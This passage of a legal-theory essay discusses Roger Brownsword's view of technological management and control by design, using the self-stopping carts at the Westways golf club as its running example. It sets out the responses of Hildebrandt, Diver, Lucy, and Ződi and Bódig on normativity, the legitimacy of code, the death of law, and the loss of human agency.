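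Brownsword's most specific recent criticism of AI law concerns the generic infrastructure, meaning the conditions people need before they can claim or exercise any rights. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, the body behind the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted a framework convention on AI that requires AI systems to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Brownsword thinks the convention should also have expressly protected these more basic conditions and provided remedies for violations.

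Because of this omission, someone who believes that an AI system threatens human existence might have to bring the case under the convention's article on privacy and data protection. Brownsword sees the same awkwardness in a climate case from April 2024, in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had breached the right to private life by doing too little about global warming. He would prefer courts to say openly that they are protecting the conditions on which all rights depend.

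Brownsword still makes some use of the registers when he writes about particular technologies. The 2024 version of Westways ends with self-stopping carts, as before, and he again describes the change in terms of the registers, but he now uses the story to ask how much technological governance people will accept. He describes a dilemma between law, which is inefficient and human, and technology, which works better but displaces people. Brownsword (2025) likewise warns in *Law’s Imperfect Governance* that technological solutions may make humans and their agency less important.

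Brownsword is sceptical of the usual European demand that AI be "human-centric". He told Peruzzo and colleagues that the purpose of AI is to take humans "out of the equation", so it is not obvious what keeping them at the centre would mean. In "Five conversations" he expects communities to keep renegotiating red lines, without reaching a final settlement.

The interview also contains his clearest recent use of the distinction between moral and prudential reasons. He thinks that to trust a person is to judge her character good enough that her word needs no guarantee. His example is companies that trade across borders. When they do not know each other, they use banks to make sure the seller gets paid and the buyer gets the goods, but after years of honest dealing they may no longer need to. Friends tell him they would not "trust" a driverless car, but when he asks what they mean, they say it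 might crash. Brownsword thinks this use of the word reduces a moral idea to a prudential one.

He is probably right about the change in meaning, but it is less clear that anyone loses by it in this case. A car has no character to judge, and it is sensible to ask whether it will crash. The loss would be more serious if people came to judge each other the same way, asking only whether a colleague was reliable.

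## What do other legal theorists dispute?

The legal theorists who have engaged most closely with Brownsword largely agree that control by design is spreading, and one is more pessimistic about it than he is. They disagree with him about whether such control is still "normative", how far it is displacing law, and what people lose when they can no longer break a rule.

### Is a design that removes a choice still normative?

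Brownsword says that a signal stops being normative once regulatees cannot disobey it. In *Legal and Technological Normativity* (2008), the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt instead uses the term "technological normativity". According to Ződi and Bódig, she argues that a device has this normativity if it encourages, compels, discourages or prevents some behaviour, whether or not anybody intended the effect.

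Hildebrandt adapts philosophers' distinction between regulative and constitutive rules. A regulative rule, such as "don't steal", governs something people could do without the rule, while a constitutive rule creates the activity, as the rules of chess create checkmate. On her account, technology regulates conduct if it pushes people in some direction but leaves them free to act otherwise, and constitutes conduct if it rules out non-compliance. A car that beeps at an unbelted driver would therefore regulate, while one that won't start would make wearing a belt part of what driving is.

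Brownsword would also distinguish between the two cars, so much of this dispute is about terminology. Neither theorist thinks the driver of the second car has a choice about the seat belt. Brownsword's argument about moral community depends on that loss of choice, so it would be no weaker if he adopted Hildebrandt's term.

The choice of term matters more when nobody planned the effect. If a town builds a library with steps at the entrance because no one thought about wheelchair users, the steps keep them out as effectively as a locked door would. Hildebrandt's term covers both. Brownsword's scheme begins with a regulator who has a view about what people should do, so it has no obvious place for the steps. He could reply that he is classifying signals and that an oversight is not one. This is consistent, but it leaves out many of the effects that badly designed buildings and software have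 on people.

Hildebrandt also ties her vocabulary to a demand for legal protection, arguing that people should be able to resist technological norms and contest them in court. The legal scholar Laurence Diver sets out this position in some detail in *Digisprudence* (2022). *Three types of normativity*, from COHUBICOL, a research project in which Hildebrandt takes part, connects the contestability of legal norms with the ambiguity of natural language. A golfer at Westways could dispute a fine by arguing that her cart was beside the green and not "on" it, but that argument would not help her if the cart had already stopped automatically.

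Brownsword makes a similar demand without calling the cart normative. William Lucy, in *Law School 2061*, a 2021 review of two of Brownsword's books, notes that Brownsword wants to rework the rule of law so that it also applies to non-normative instruments. But Hildebrandt's requirement that people can resist would presumably rule out the self-stopping cart even if every member had voted for it, whereas Brownsword's triple licence could allow it.

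Ződi and Bódig reject both vocabularies. They argue that regulation is always normative for some people and non-normative for others. The old rule at Westways guided the golfers. The new arrangement guides whoever is responsible for the carts' settings, who could still get them wrong or refuse to apply them. They call it "misleading at best" to describe the arrangement as simply non-normative. They also think Hildebrandt has to ignore what designers intend to describe norms without authors.

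Brownsword can accept most of this. He defines the registers by the signal that reaches the regulatee, and Ződi and Bódig acknowledge that he has noticed the shift of attention to designers. He worries that if only the person who programs the carts at Westways still has to think about sparing the greens, the club depends on that person's conscience and no longer on the golfers'.

### The decision and the design

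Diver, a former web developer at a small design firm, thinks Brownsword pays too little attention to what such programmers do. He finds three criteria for legitimate code in Brownsword's work: people should keep some choice, they should have a say in making the norms, and they should have a "regulatory margin", a delay that allows debate before technology takes over. Brownsword has also adapted the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller's principles of legality, which require rules to be public, clear and fairly constant, among other things. For Brownsword, publicity means telling people that regulators propose to use a technology and giving them a fair chance to take part in the decision.

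Diver objects that these tests mostly concern the decision to use code, not the code itself. Suppose the members of Westways debate the self-stopping carts and vote for them. The programmer then draws the boundary ten metres too wide, makes the carts record every member's route and provides no way to report a mistake. The debate may have been exemplary, but the members approved very little of what the carts do.

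Diver also doubts that small software companies would submit to the procedure Brownsword has suggested, which resembles an application for planning permission. He would rather build protection into every product, whatever its purpose. He thinks users should have some choice, be able to see what the software does and who made it, and have time to reflect before it acts. They should also be able to challenge it in court.

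This objection seems right, but it does little to weaken Brownsword's position. He concedes that a use of technology might be unacceptable even if the underlying policy is compatible with the rule of law. The triple licence also applies to technological measures, so regulators could use it to test the finished cart as well as the plan. But they would still need something like Diver's list to know what to look for.

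### Is technology superseding law?

Brownsword has suggested that technological disruption could be a "game-ender" for law. In *The Death of Law* (2022), Lucy goes further and predicts that law will die before 2061, the centenary of H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law*.

He expects "law's abstract judgement" to disappear, meaning modern law's habit of ignoring most of the differences between people. Modern law gives people the same basic rights, holds them to general standards and accepts few excuses. It holds a driver who crashes because she slept badly to the same standard as everyone else. In feudal England, by contrast, a person's rights depended on whether he was a baron, a cleric or a serf. Regulators who control people through design have no particular reason to treat them as equals, since software can set different limits for each person.

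Lucy cites the decline of the civil trial as part of his evidence. In American federal courts, trials resolved 15.2% of civil cases in 1940 but only 1.8% in 2002. He argues that policy-makers and others came to regard litigation as a kind of disease, and that technology which makes disputes impossible looks like a cure. But the decline was well under way before regulators had much of this technology, so it is weak evidence that technology is killing law.

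Ződi and Bódig consider talk of law's death premature. They start from an account of normative guidance close to Brownsword's. To guide people normatively is to subject them to expectations that change what others will regard as justifiable conduct, and to get them to comply while disobedience remains a practicable option. A speed limit guides a driver in this way, but a limiter she cannot override does not guide her at all, and they agree with Brownsword that it no longer engages her practical reason. They also share his complaint that legal theorists focus on too narrow an image of law.

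Their disagreement is about what technology is replacing. When theorists contrast law with code, they tend to think of old areas of law such as crime, contract and negligence, which leave people a lot of freedom in how they comply. Modern states also have a lot of "compliance regulation", which specifies what people must do, often step by step. For example, negligence law requires the owner of a building to take reasonable care that nobody gets hurt, while a compliance rule requires a fire alarm of a certain specification. Ződi and Bódig trace such rules to the labour protection laws of the nineteenth century and date their mass use to the 1960s and 1970s.

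Detailed rules are fairly easy to turn into software. A company might begin with a program that reminds staff of each safety check. Regulators could later make the program compulsory, and its designers could eventually stop a machine from starting until staff had completed every check. Nobody would then need to tell staff about the obligation. On this account, control by design continues what states were already doing with rules. Governments also have reasons to encourage it, because voters want a lot of regulation, while money and expert staff are scarce.

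The change is most advanced on internet platforms, where Ződi and Bódig say that control by code is the default. State law still applies there. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to run a complaints system and give reasons for their decisions, but largely lets them decide how far their users' freedom of expression extends. When Ződi and Bódig wrote, the EU's Digital Markets Act covered 22 services belonging to six companies. They fear that regulators who constantly negotiate with a few powerful companies may come to accept more control by design without ever choosing to.

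Ződi and Bódig conclude that law faces a changing balance between ways of controlling conduct, and that scholars should worry less about "non-normative signals" and more about designing institutions. Their account of where the technology came from is persuasive, but it does not answer Brownsword's argument about moral community, because they deliberately set aside the risks to freedom and autonomy. A state could keep its parliament, courts and regulators while its citizens encountered fewer and fewer moral signals in daily life.

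Brownsword can also point out that he does not predict a complete replacement. In his more recent work, he uses "Law 1.0" for applying general principles to cases, "Law 2.0" for asking whether rules serve their purposes, and "Law 3.0" for considering technological solutions alongside rules. Ződi and Bódig, however, argue that lawyers in every field need both principles and purposes, so the contrast between Law 1.0 and Law 2.0 is suspect.

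Lucy makes a similar criticism in the 2021 review, partly in the voice of imaginary historians in 2061. They point out that in 1751 four select committees were already trying to organise Britain's statutes on trade, highways, felonies and the poor. Lawmakers were evidently pursuing one purpose after another, with little regard for coherence, long before Law 2.0. But the historians also see a clean break, complete by the late 1970s, between law and a "regulatory paradigm" that treats every social difficulty as a fault to repair. Lucy therefore thinks the change was sharper than Brownsword allows, while Ződi and Bódig think it was less novel. Neither criticism undermines the registers, because they describe the signals in a particular setting, whatever its date.

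### Does less choice mean less agency?

In *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, Lucy argues that a wholesale move from law to technological management would reduce human agency in the world. In his account, an agent knows something about the world, deliberates about it and has some control over how she acts in it. Going to the supermarket and becoming a heart surgeon both take agency, and many animals probably have it too.

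Autonomy is more demanding than agency. Lucy follows the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom an autonomous person can stand back from her desires and decide which to act on. Someone who skilfully pursues every impulse is therefore an agent but not autonomous. A person may also be autonomous while exercising hardly any agency, for example if she has decided to spend her life in pure contemplation while others look after her. But most people need agency to carry out their decisions about their lives, so losing it usually threatens their autonomy as well.

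Lucy then imagines that regulators replace most of private law with technology overnight. Blockchains execute contracts automatically, electronic fences guard property, and an unchallengeable digital register records who owns what. Infallible driverless cars and AI surgeons end negligence claims. All else being equal, it seems obvious that people would have less room for agency, because they could no longer decide whether to keep a contract or drive carefully. Lucy considers three objections to this intuition.

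People might use the time they saved for better things, so that their agency would shift to other activities rather than disappear. Lucy accepts that this is possible but thinks it unlikely, because technology companies have so far shown little respect for their users' agency and privacy. This is a reason to distrust those companies, so it would carry less weight if a public body ran the system.

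Another objection is that machines would gain the agency that people lost. Lucy cannot dismiss this by denying that machines are agents, because his definition is broad enough to include them. Hildebrandt, whose work he uses here, counts as an agent even an application that turns on the heating when the temperature falls. Lucy replies that people matter for their own sake, while machines are tools that matter only for their usefulness, so a transfer of agency from people to machines is a loss even if the total stays the same.

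The remaining objection is that nobody can count agency. Lucy borrows a method that the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter developed for measuring freedom. If F is the number of actions a person is free to perform, and U is the number that other people prevent her from performing, then:

overall freedom = F / (F + U)

Using the formula requires knowing what counts as a single action. If a man tenses his finger, fires a gun, kills a hostage-taker and saves four lives, Carter counts this as one action, because the rest follows foreseeably from the movement of the finger. He also counts types of action, such as buying a book, instead of every possible purchase, and includes only actions that could happen in combination.

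In Lucy's example, one person can walk down a street, take and drink a neighbour's orange juice, and walk away. An electronic fence stops a second person from taking the juice. The first person can do all three actions and the second only two, so Lucy concludes that the first has one more opportunity for agency. He claims only that such counting is possible in principle, and admits that it would be very difficult for a whole society.

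Even a successful count would miss much of what concerns Brownsword. Lucy recognises that people exercise agency when they refrain from doing something, but Carter's method leaves refraining out. At Westways, the considerate golfer acts morally by refraining from driving across the green. Surveillance would also hardly change the count, even if it pushed moral reasons aside as Brownsword fears.

The two losses can also differ greatly in size. Suppose a woman has 1,000 options and regulators remove ten, all ways to cheat or injure other people. By the formula she keeps 99% of her freedom, but she may have lost most of her occasions to be honest or considerate when it mattered. New technology might give her more options than before, such as new films and places to visit, without replacing any of those occasions. Conversely, two prisoners in one cell have very few options, but they must decide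 every day whether to share their food and keep their word.

Lucy and Brownsword are closer on why the freedom to do wrong is worth having. Lucy considers the reply that people would lose only the chance to break the law, which is nothing to regret. He answers that agency may have value even when someone uses it badly. Brownsword can make the weaker claim that the value lies in doing right when one could have done wrong.

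Lucy adds in "The Death of Law" that agency is a skill, like playing the piano, and that people need to practise and make mistakes to keep it up. This resembles Brownsword's claim about moral learning. Brownsword could also reply that he already protects agency, since he counts the conditions for developing and practising it as part of the generic infrastructure. Lucy observed in the 2021 review that the duty to protect these conditions prevents regulators from using technological management as their default. The overnight replacement of private law would therefore probably fail Brownsword's own test. The test's implications for a single device are less clear, because neither writer specifies how much practice people need, and someone who never drives or signs a contract may still get plenty at home and at work.
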